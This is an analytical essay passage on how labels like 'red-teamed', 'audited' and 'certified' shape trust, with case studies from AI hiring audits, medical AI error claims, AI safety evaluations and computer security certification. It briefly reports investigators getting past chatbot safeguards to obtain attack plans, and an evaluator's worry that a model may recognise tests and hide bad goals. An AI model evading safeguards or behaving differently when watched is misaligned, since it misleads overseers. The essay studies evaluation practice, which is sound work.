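To measure overtrust, researchers need a system whose errors they control. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues used one in a 2026 experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI to identify bacterial infestations. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, participants who had learned that the AI was certified gave it an average trust score of 3.53 before using it, compared with 3.19 for an uncertified one. They also reported less vigilance (3.67 compared with 3.87).

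Most of that difference disappeared once they had used the system. Their trust and vigilance then depended mainly on how reliable it had been, and certification no longer directly affected either. Certification also improved some decisions. When the AI was unreliable, people who thought it was certified were more likely to follow its correct advice. Users must reject bad advice too, but this result doesn't fit the simple idea that a label worsens decisions by raising trust.

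The result may not apply to red teaming, because the participants could see the AI's mistakes as they worked. A company that buys a chatbot because it was "red-teamed" may never see the failures that matter most, such as detailed help with a weapon, in which case ordinary use would do little to correct a false first impression.

### Who issued the label and who reads it

Some studies suggest that a bare claim of red teaming would have less effect than a certificate. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment, found that trust seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems, and increased it only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, also found that the effect of a certificate on job applicants depended heavily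 on whether they trusted the label.

A developer that says it has red-teamed its own model is vouching for itself, and people seem to notice that kind of conflict of interest. Gaballah and colleagues interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, and both groups preferred independent certifiers. Only one lay user supported private companies as certifiers, according to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*. If readers are equally wary of developers' red-teaming claims, the third step of the argument fails for many of them.

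The experts in those interviews were more sceptical of certification than the lay users and wanted to know how sound the process was. This supports a common objection to the overtrust argument, that people who understand AI testing aren't misled by the name. A specialist who reads "red-teamed" will look for the threat model, the version tested and the number of attempts.

But the objection applies only to a small group. Many of the people who act on these reports are neither lay users nor specialists in AI testing. A hospital manager choosing software, a legislative aide drafting a bill or a reporter on a deadline may know a lot about AI without knowing what a helpful-only model is. Familiarity with AI may not do much to prevent overtrust. In the second study by de Almeida and colleagues, people who gave their own understanding of AI higher ratings trusted the system slightly more. Self-ratings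 are a poor measure of expertise, though, so this doesn't show that experts trust AI too easily.

The term confuses specialists too, and CSET traces some of that confusion to the lack of agreed best practices. An expert can avoid being misled by checking the details of a test, but only if the developer has published them or will share them on request.

People can also adjust their trust when they are told what an assessment covers. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found that, for high-risk uses, participants trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the process of developing it or for the company's management of AI. Readers who learned that a test had covered only a model without its safeguards, and not the product on sale, might similarly adjust their trust.

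### When the news is bad

People can also read too much into alarming results. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 happened in capability tests with some safeguards switched off. Someone who mistook these for tests of the finished products would think the products were more dangerous than the evidence showed. In this case the ambiguity leads to too little trust, so the third step of the argument has to change. Readers may assume whichever meaning fits the tone of the story, which may not always be the most reassuring one.

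A reassuring label can also lower trust. In the bacteria experiment, a certified AI that performed poorly disappointed people more than an uncertified one with the same faults, and that disappointment lowered their trust. OwnYourAI attributes this to the high expectations the certificate created. If "extensively red-teamed" raises expectations in the same way, a later jailbreak could reduce trust in a developer more than if the developer had never used the phrase.

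Someone who trusts one system too much because its developer reported a clean test, and another too little because its developer reported a failure, is wrong about both. Developers would also benefit from secrecy if readers reacted this way. A developer that publishes 40 failures in full gives reporters far more to write about than one that writes a single sentence about red teaming. CSET found that workshop participants from academia, government and industry all wanted more transparency, but a company has reason to withhold findings if it expects readers to treat each one as a scandal.

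"Miscalibration" might be a better name for the overall problem than "overtrust," because it covers both too much and too little trust relative to the evidence.

### Whether companies' incentives are the real cause

Another objection is that overtrust comes from companies that want to look safe and would exaggerate whatever the tests were called. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, observe that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform or overstate their commitment to responsible AI. Outsiders' limited access to the systems makes this easier to get away with.

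Spelda and Stritecky ask why people accept safety claims about large language models when the available methods can't guarantee safety. They argue that companies make a visible routine of training, testing and announcing research plans, and that this routine reassures the public and regulators more than the tests justify. Governments contribute by demanding guarantees that nobody can provide. On this account, giving each test its own name wouldn't narrow the gap between what policymakers want and what testing can show. But this is an argument about how institutions behave, and Spelda and Stritecky didn't measure what readers believe.

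According to the ACLU of Florida, Turow thinks marketers know that the public misunderstands privacy policies and benefit from the mistake. The ACLU also explains that, outside a few regulated areas, American companies can generally do what they like with personal data, but federal law treats it as deceptive if they promise one thing and do another. Companies therefore have an incentive to use a title that sounds protective but promises nothing.

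The term "red-teamed" offers a similar advantage. A company can truthfully write "Our model was extensively red-teamed" after almost any test and benefit if readers interpret it generously. The company doesn't have to claim that nobody can get past its safeguards, which one amateur could quickly disprove.

The shared name can create uncertainty even without a commercial motive. If a university laboratory with nothing to sell reports that it "red-teamed" a model, readers still can't tell whether it studied the model's abilities or its safeguards. Requiring a company to name each test precisely would not remove its commercial motive, and it could still put the most flattering test first. But readers would at least know what the company had measured, and critics could ask about the tests it left out.

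CSET suggests making developers liable for harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to test more thoroughly. But it warns that such harm is hard to quantify and that liability alone might not make companies more open about their tests. Even if companies tested more, readers might still not know what "red-teamed" meant.

### An experiment on the words themselves

The experiments above concern certificates and seals, and the surveys concern privacy policies. Researchers could measure how the term "red-teamed" affects readers' trust by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same test.

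Suppose six contractors each spent 40 minutes trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Two succeeded, and the developer then fixed the problems they found. All participants in the experiment read the same short product description, in which only the sentence about testing differs.

| What participants read about testing | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how much people trust the product without any claim |
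| "The model was extensively tested" | Shows the effect of any vague claim about testing |
| "The model was extensively red-teamed" | Shows the effect of the name |
| "Testers tried to get past the model's safeguards" | Shows the effect of naming the activity |
| The full record of the test | Shows how much people trust the product when they know the facts |

The last group provides the benchmark that the experiments with imaginary systems lacked. If people who read "red-teamed" trust the product more than people who read the full record, the difference is an imperfect measure of overtrust. Readers of the full record can misjudge it too, so the researchers could also ask specialists what the record supports.

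The comparison between "tested" and "red-teamed" matters most for the argument about the name. If both phrases raise trust by the same amount, the cause is the missing detail, and an equally vague new name would have the same effect. If "red-teamed" raises trust more, the word itself contributes. "Red-teamed" might also raise trust less, since some participants won't know what it means.

A second version of the experiment could test whether people mistake one activity for another. Its full record would describe biologists questioning a model with its safeguards off. The sentence "The model was extensively red-teamed" is true of the records in both versions, so the group that reads it can stay the same. Researchers would ask each group which conclusions follow, for instance that the product refuses dangerous requests. If readers of "red-teamed" draw the conclusions that fit the safeguard test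 about as often as people who read that test's record, they are assuming the word refers to that test, though it could refer to either.

Participants should also make a decision with money at stake, because the trust they report may not affect their behaviour. They could divide a fixed budget between buying the product and paying for more checks, and earn a bonus that depends on how the product performs. Other groups could read that the testers found a serious failure, to see whether the same vague wording makes people overreact.

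The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

people, where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation. An effect as large as that of the label on trust in competence in the UK study, where *d* was about 0.66, would need only 37 people in each group. But a difference between two similar phrases is likely to be smaller. If *d* is 0.2, each group needs 400 people, or 2,000 for the five groups in the table.

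Members of the public would be the easiest to recruit, but they rarely decide whether to deploy an AI system. A separate sample of procurement staff, officials and journalists would test the objection that informed readers aren't misled. If these readers also infer more from the phrase "red teaming" than the record supports, the problem isn't limited to people who have never heard of it.

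## Reports that were read as proof of safety or of danger

When a report and a later description of it are both public, anyone can compare them to see what changed. Such comparisons can show some of what an experiment on wording would measure. The four cases below concern a hiring audit, an advertised error rate, a promise of access for evaluators and a government test of chatbots. None of the organisations presented its work mainly as red teaming, so the cases also show how descriptions of tests can mislead readers even without that name.

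### An audit of one HireVue product

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. In 2019, AI researchers called its facial analysis "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). HireVue then hired a consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), to look for unfairness and bias.

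ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored webcam interviews and games on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked the candidates. Those at the top advanced to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

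ORCAA described its audit of HireVue as "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. ORCAA and HireVue then agreed on which worries mattered most and what to do about them. ORCAA also reviewed HireVue's own bias checks, which compare the pass rates of different groups. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93. If the sample is large enough, HireVue treats a ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a practically significant difference. HireVue could not routinely run these checks for religion or disability, because employers often don't collect that data.

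ORCAA wrote that "this was not a comprehensive audit" and that it had left out custom assessments, which predict things like a candidate's future sales. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, so the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA checked that the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would give, but not whether high scorers went on to do the job well. It also relied on HireVue's account of which fixes the company had made.

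HireVue announced the results in a January 2021 press release (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA's first finding, about the ready-made assessments, was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted the sentence but replaced "the assessments" with "[HireVue] assessments". The brackets mark the change, but the new wording seems to cover everything HireVue sells. The press release also called the audited case "a representative use case", which is close to the opposite of what ORCAA had written.

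HireVue may have meant that the case was representative of its ready-made assessments. It said that the audit concerned early-career hiring, and it told readers where to get the full report. But SHRM, a trade body for human resources staff, left out those details when it repeated in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised".

An article that Low (2021) reposted soon accused HireVue of "mischaracterizing the audit". The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are "simply good PR". HireVue's Kevin Parker later told HR Brew that the company had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust. HireVue also hired a different firm, DCI Consulting Group, for another external bias audit.

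The audit did lead HireVue to change its software, which had been setting aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they had too little content. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a key cause. HireVue started scoring those answers automatically and reported that the gap had closed. The audit may therefore have improved the product while the publicity overstated what ORCAA had checked. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, examined early audits of hiring software and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own".

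### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", but that definition includes no criteria for calling a hallucination severe or critical.

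The phrase "<1 per 100,000" also doesn't specify 100,000 of what. Pieces had announced that its product had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, up to about 54 of those could contain a severe error. If it is per statement, and each summary has 20 statements, there could be up to about 1,080 severe errors. Either rate might be acceptable, but a hospital would want to know which one applied.

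By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate of such errors was below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, this would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could check them faster, but the company would then have to measure how many severe errors the software missed.

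The Texas Attorney General's investigation found that the metrics for Pieces' products were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The settlement involved no payment, according to the law firm Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

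Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reported. It stressed that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, not a financial settlement. The agreement did not establish the true error rate. Reading it as proof that the software had injured patients would also be a mistake, because the allegations concerned advertising.

### What an outside evaluator vouches for

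Developers of the most capable models now also have outside evaluators, whose reports often combine a conclusion the company would like to quote with a long list of reservations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Someone could quote that agreement accurately and still leave out most of what METR found.

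METR found "significant issues" in the reasoning behind the overall conclusion, three of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, and three of its four main supporting claims. METR was "uncertain" about one of those claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR had two main objections. Opus 4.6 might have recognised when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less informative. Anthropic also had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a reviewer working before release wouldn't have had.

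Quoting only the criticism would also mislead readers. METR defines a "significant" issue as one that adds meaningful uncertainty but doesn't change the report's key conclusion. It had a separate grade, "critical", for problems that would change the conclusion, and gave that grade to none of the issues.

METR also read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged that publishing them would not have significantly improved public understanding. But METR dropped or downgraded some of its objections after private correspondence with Anthropic, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning.

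Some evaluators and researchers doubt that anyone can yet verify the safety of these models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

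CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In an NPR article on the field, Huo (2026) raises questions about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence, but the headline, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, implies that evaluators have such a test.

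Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Such a claim therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models as of March 2024.

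Government testing can be even harder to interpret. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had published results for five language models without naming them. The missing names kept companies from advertising the results as clearance for their products, but also kept customers from using them to avoid a weak product.

The US Commerce Department announced on 5 May 2026 that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before deployment. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that within a week the department had removed the details from its website. The link later led to the website of CAISI, the federal centre responsible for the tests. People who repeated that the government tests these models could no longer read the department's own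 description of the arrangement.

### OpenAI's promise of "employee level" access

A developer can also gain trust by saying how much evaluators will be allowed to see. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside safety evaluators "employee level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research.

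The pilot programme "appears much more restrictive" than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had started at all, but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken its word. It presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. It didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. OpenAI calls the pilot the first phase, so the final terms could still match Altman's pledge.

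Unlike in HireVue's case, the generous description came before the work. If one of the assessors later reports no serious problems, people who remember the September promise may assume that the assessor could look at anything an employee could, and so give the result more weight than it deserves. Even full access wouldn't make the result conclusive, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. The assessor would still need a test capable of finding the problem.

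### Attack plans from four chatbots

In November 2026, a US government report prompted the opposite worry, that chatbots were ready to help terrorists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the chatbots produced information for bomb attacks and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours.

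This was a safeguard stress test of products that anyone can use, unlike that summer's hacking tests, in which the testers had lowered the safeguards. All four platforms' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which gave them evidence of the quality of the answers as well as the weakness of the safeguards.

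GAO cautioned that the information wasn't new, although the chatbots could assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. It also said the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO withheld the most sensitive details, but ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) and GAO's summary reveal much about the test's design.

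| Detail of the test | What GAO made public |
|---|---|
| Products tested | All four names, but not which product gave which plan |
| Choice of scenario | Random: each platform got either a bomb attack or a grid attack |
| Number of runs | One for each platform |
| Getting past the safeguards | "Common" techniques, with no public instructions |
| Specific results and model information | Redacted, though GAO shared its findings with the companies on request |

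One success on one platform proves that a break is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen. If all four platforms had the same chance *p* of producing a plan in each run, and the runs were independent, the chance of four successes out of four would be *p*⁴, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.47. Four successes are therefore hard to reconcile with an average success rate far below one half. For any one platform, the same calculation rules out only rates below 5%. These rates are for hours of work by investigators who knew how to get around safeguards, not for a single question from an ordinary user.

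The headlines varied in how much of this they kept. ABC News included the words "despite safeguards". CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* added "when asked to", which suggests that the chatbots simply complied. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, wrote that the safeguards had "failed to prevent" the plans, which is accurate and makes clear that safeguards were in place.

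The plans also had mistakes, according to Mascaro's (2026) Associated Press story, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. One put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets difficult to see. GAO still judged the plans viable after checking them, so these mistakes don't invalidate the finding.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation and was about to take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee, said the threat was "no longer theoretical". She promised that one of her first hearings in the new year would cover AI risks. She also said that without action from Congress, a major attack planned with AI was "a question of when — not if". GAO's conclusion was milder, describing misuse as "a growing risk" and the technology as something that "can potentially be dangerous".

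Hassan's first statement has support beyond the GAO test, since authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. The second is a forecast that four test runs can't justify. To estimate how much chatbots raise the chance of an attack, researchers would need to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them lack only a plan, and how much better they do with AI than without it.

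The companies' replies don't settle much either. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had since made improvements. That may be true, but the improved safeguards would need to be tested again. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, though it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

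GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) described the agency's covert tests of other federal agencies as "red team" operations, meaning among other things that GAO didn't warn those agencies in advance. It also claimed that such operations had given Congress "irrefutable evidence" of how agencies cope with real threats. When investigators get through a checkpoint with forged papers, they do have irrefutable evidence that it can be done, but not of how often an impostor would succeed.

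In its later work on generative AI, GAO uses the term "red teaming" differently and explains that it has been "more closely associated with penetration testing". GAO titled its 2026 report "Covert Testing", which is less ambiguous, but some of the coverage still left out the part about the safeguards.

### Name, quotation and missing detail

One way to compare the causes is to change one thing in each case and ask whether the misleading impression would remain.

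| Case | A more exact name | Fuller quotation | More published detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Would help a little | Would fix most of it | Little need, since the report was public |
| Pieces | Would help if "severe" had a clear definition | Unlikely to help | Would help most |
| OpenAI's assessors | Would help, since "employee level" promised a lot | Would help if OpenAI quoted Altman's pledge beside the pilot's terms | Would help readers judge later results |
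| GAO | Little need, since "covert testing" was accurate | Would fix the impression that chatbots simply complied | Would help experts, but might also help attackers |

Selective wording caused the most confusion in the HireVue case. The word "audit" may have added to it, because it suggests fixed criteria, while ORCAA wrote that fairness work has "few hard and fast rules". But a narrower title, such as "review of one early-career assessment", wouldn't have stopped HireVue from changing the subject of ORCAA's sentence. Keeping the original sentence and adding "in the one use we examined" would have prevented most of the confusion.

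Readers could quote Pieces' claim in full and still not know what counted as severe, what the 100,000 referred to or how Pieces had done the counting. The name matters mainly because a definition was missing. If Pieces had replaced "severe" with "life-threatening" and changed nothing else, hospitals would have had a clearer idea of the harm but still not known whether the number was right.

In the GAO case, adding a few words to a headline would have helped more than renaming the test. GAO could also have reported how many times each platform refused before the investigators succeeded. That would have been safer than publishing everything, since the missing details include instructions for getting dangerous help.

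These cases suggest that precise names alone would prevent only some misreadings. They don't show which cause is most common, because critics, regulators or reporters had already noticed a problem in each one. For the same reason, they probably make vague names seem less important than they are. HireVue's edit was easy to catch because ORCAA's original sentence was public. When a company writes only that its model was "extensively red-teamed", readers may have no original sentence to compare it with, and those who draw the wrong conclusion may never find out.

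## What security testing learned about naming its tests

Computer security has long had separate names for activities that AI developers tend to group together as red teaming. Its history shows that precise names help people considerably in choosing a test but do little to stop them from overtrusting a passing result.

### Five kinds of test

NIST's widely used *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides security assessment into three methods. Testers can use a system and compare what happens with what should happen, examine documents and settings, or interview staff. The guide recommends combining methods because no single technique gives a complete picture.

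A vulnerability scan automatically identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known flaws. In a vulnerability assessment, someone also works out how serious the flaws are and how to fix them. The assessor doesn't exploit the flaws to prove they are real, according to Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the New South Wales government.

In a penetration test, the testers exploit security weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines the test in *CHECK penetration testing* as trying to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". In a red team exercise, the attackers pursue a goal, such as stealing customer records, by any route through the organisation that the rules allow. An audit compares the organisation with written criteria.

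| Test | Goal | Scope | Are the defenders warned? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Detect known flaws quickly | Every machine the scanner can reach | Usually, since they often run it | A list of possible flaws, including false alarms |
| Vulnerability assessment | Decide which flaws matter | The same machines, with human review | Yes | A ranked list with suggested fixes |
| Penetration test | Find out whether an attacker could get in, and how | An agreed set of systems | Sometimes | Proven routes in, with evidence |
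| Red team exercise | Find out whether a realistic attacker could reach a goal unnoticed | The organisation, including its staff and buildings | Usually only a few senior people know | An account of the attack and the response |
| Audit | Check compliance with a standard | Whatever the standard covers | Yes | A verdict on each requirement |

The boundaries are less clear in practice. The NCSC notes in *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* that suppliers also sell scanners as "vulnerability assessment systems". Scarfone and colleagues say penetration tests can include break-ins and deceptive phone calls, which makes some of these tests hard to tell from red team exercises.

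### One company, five results

Harbour Pharmacy is an invented chain with 30 shops and a website where patients order repeat prescriptions. Suppose it pays for all five tests in one year and fixes nothing between them.

The scan takes a night and produces 212 warnings. One concerns a web server that has lacked a security update for two years. Another, rated moderate, is for unencrypted passwords on a file server, though the server is public and doesn't use passwords. Two warnings rated low are for a web page that reveals staff usernames and a login page that allows unlimited guesses. The scanner misses a stockroom computer that was switched off. It also misses a mistake in the ordering site, where changing a number in the web address brings up another patient's prescription. The NCSC explains that network scanners generally can't navigate web applications, though specialised scanners can.

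For the assessment, an analyst discards the false alarms, lowers the file server's rating and puts the missing update first, but leaves the two low ratings unchanged. Scarfone and colleagues warn about such ratings because individually minor weaknesses can be serious in combination, and a scanner that rates each one separately can leave an assessor "falsely confident". Scanners also often use their own risk levels instead of the common CVSS score, so "high" on a three-level scale may not match "high" on a five-level one.

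The penetration testers have two weeks and permission to attack the website. They use the usernames and the unlimited guesses to get into a pharmacist's account. They also notice the number in the web address. But they don't look at the stockroom computer or try to trick the help desk, because both are outside the agreed scope. A real attacker could ignore the scope and take longer than two weeks.

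The red team has three months to reach the patient records, and only two directors know about it. A team member phones the help desk, pretends to be a pharmacist who has forgotten her password, and gets a new one within four minutes. The team copies the records that night and triggers an alert, but nobody reads it until Thursday. None of the other tests would have revealed this delay. The red team never touches the outdated web server, because it doesn't need to. According to Scarfone and colleagues, covert testers normally use the most basic weaknesses they can find and don't try to list every weakness.

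The auditor reads policies, samples records and talks to managers. She finds that 11 former employees still have working accounts because no rule requires anyone to close them. She also confirms that Harbour scans its network every month, as the NCSC recommends, and that it has an alarm system and a written procedure for responding to alarms. Harbour passes on all three points, even though its staff ignored a real alarm for days.

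How Harbour should use these results depends on what it thinks a penetration test is for. The NCSC compares the test to a health check that finds problems before they do harm. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a page for software testers, compares it to a financial audit, which checks whether the internal team is doing its job. If the test is like an audit, getting into the pharmacist's account matters less than learning that Harbour's own analyst had left both flaws rated "low". If Harbour fixed only those two flaws, it could make the same mistake with others in its next assessment.

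### Target's certificate and its breach

Companies that handle payment cards are expected to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. It lists vulnerability scans and penetration tests as separate requirements, but a company that meets all the standard's requirements receives a single verdict, "compliant".

The security company Trustwave gave the American retailer Target that verdict on 20 September 2013. Thieves began stealing card details 68 days later, on 27 November, and continued until 18 December. In *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*, Target's finance chief, Mulligan (2014), told the US Senate that an intruder had used a supplier's stolen login to get in. The intruder then put malware on the cash registers that copied card details before Target's system encrypted them. The theft affected about 40 million card accounts, and the intruder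 also got some personal details of up to 70 million people.

Days after the breach, Target hired security experts from Verizon to probe its network. According to a confidential report obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), they found that nothing would stop an intruder inside the network from taking control of every cash register in every store. Someone who knew only that Target was "compliant" could not have inferred this, because a compliance verdict doesn't describe how far an intruder could get.

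This doesn't prove that Trustwave made a mistake. It compared Target with a written standard in September, while Verizon attacked the network in December. The network may have changed in between. Digital Transactions, a payments magazine, reported that Target had joined a growing list of companies that suffered a breach within a year of passing their inspection. That list doesn't show whether the standard works, because if nearly all large retailers pass, nearly all those that suffer a breach will have passed too. To find out, someone would have to compare breach rates among similar companies that did and didn't comply.

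There is better evidence of how people interpreted the certificate. Target's chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, said that the company had met the standard but added, "Nonetheless, we suffered a data breach." His "nonetheless" implies that compliance was a reason to expect safety. Specialists were less surprised. *Target Breach Lesson* (Mello, 2014) reported that experts "know as gospel" that compliance is not the same as security. The confusion therefore arose when the results of several tests reached other people as one word, not from the vocabulary testers used among themselves.

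### The threat behind the Windows 2000 rating

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that the Windows 2000 operating system had reached Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002), 15 countries accepted the standard, and Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the certification.

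A Common Criteria result normally has two parts. A protection profile lists the security requirements and describes the threats the product should withstand. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, expresses how confident a buyer can be that the product meets those requirements. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* why the level means little by itself. In his example, a customer needs software that paints the screen black, but a program that very reliably paints it red could still earn EAL4.

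The profile for Windows 2000 assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. Shapiro paraphrased this as advice not to connect the system to the internet or use it for email.

The official US report on the evaluation, the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), supports Shapiro's main point but not all of his criticism. It describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment", in which one organisation manages the whole network. But it also assumes that users may try to get round the controls, so Shapiro went too far when he wrote that one malicious employee would be enough to ruin a company. The evaluators also ran Microsoft's full set of automated tests on five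 configurations and added tests of their own, although Shapiro claimed that an EAL4 evaluation doesn't have to examine the software at all.

Jim Hughes, another engineer, pointed out that the profile described the level of risk as "moderate". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, replied that the word was "very unfortunate" and blamed "grade inflation". He thought people in the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated the levels because they feared that security assurance would otherwise look impossibly difficult. If he was right, even a buyer who looked up the profile could have thought too highly of the rating.

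Most buyers probably didn't look it up. Microsoft (2002) left the profile out of its announcement and boasted of the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" that any operating system had achieved. In the same announcement, an analyst at the research firm Gartner recommended such certification as a top criterion for all software purchases. Microsoft's longer *Overview* named the profile and conceded that certified products can have vulnerabilities, but it didn't mention the mild threat.

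Journalists passed on some of the caution. In *Windows 2000 gains government-based security certification*, Fontana (2002) wrote that Windows 2000 had been "certified as secure" but that this didn't make it "bulletproof". Another trade publication's headline was just *Windows 2000 Passes Security Test*. Nobody seems to have surveyed buyers at the time, so these examples can't show how many were misled. Even Jarvis (2004), who wrote *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* in reply to people who kept citing Shapiro's critique, agreed that people often overstate what such a rating means for security.

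Fontana reported that the rating let US agencies use Windows 2000 without a special waiver in systems that handle sensitive or classified data. Such agencies face the determined, well-funded attackers that the profile excluded. A closed, centrally managed government network might have come close to the conditions the profile assumed, so this use wasn't necessarily reckless. But an official who knew only the label "EAL4" had no reason to check whether the network met those conditions.

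### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A seal can mislead even readers who know what it is supposed to mean. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe with other sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

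Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it suits least. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot and can get one if the certifier's standards are low. Sites in a stricter Better Business Bureau programme didn't show this pattern, so the fault lay in how TRUSTe awarded its seals rather than in seals generally.

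About 95% of the TRUSTe sites were still fine by the same measure. The seal covered how a site handled personal data, which wasn't exactly what SiteAdvisor checked. But a customer who took the seal as a sign of a safer-than-average site would have been wrong.

The same thing could happen with claims of red teaming. Any developer can say it red-teamed its model, and a little-known company with weak safeguards might benefit more from the claim than a company with a strong reputation. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could check whether models whose developers advertise red teaming are harder to break than the rest.

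### Separate tests in European law

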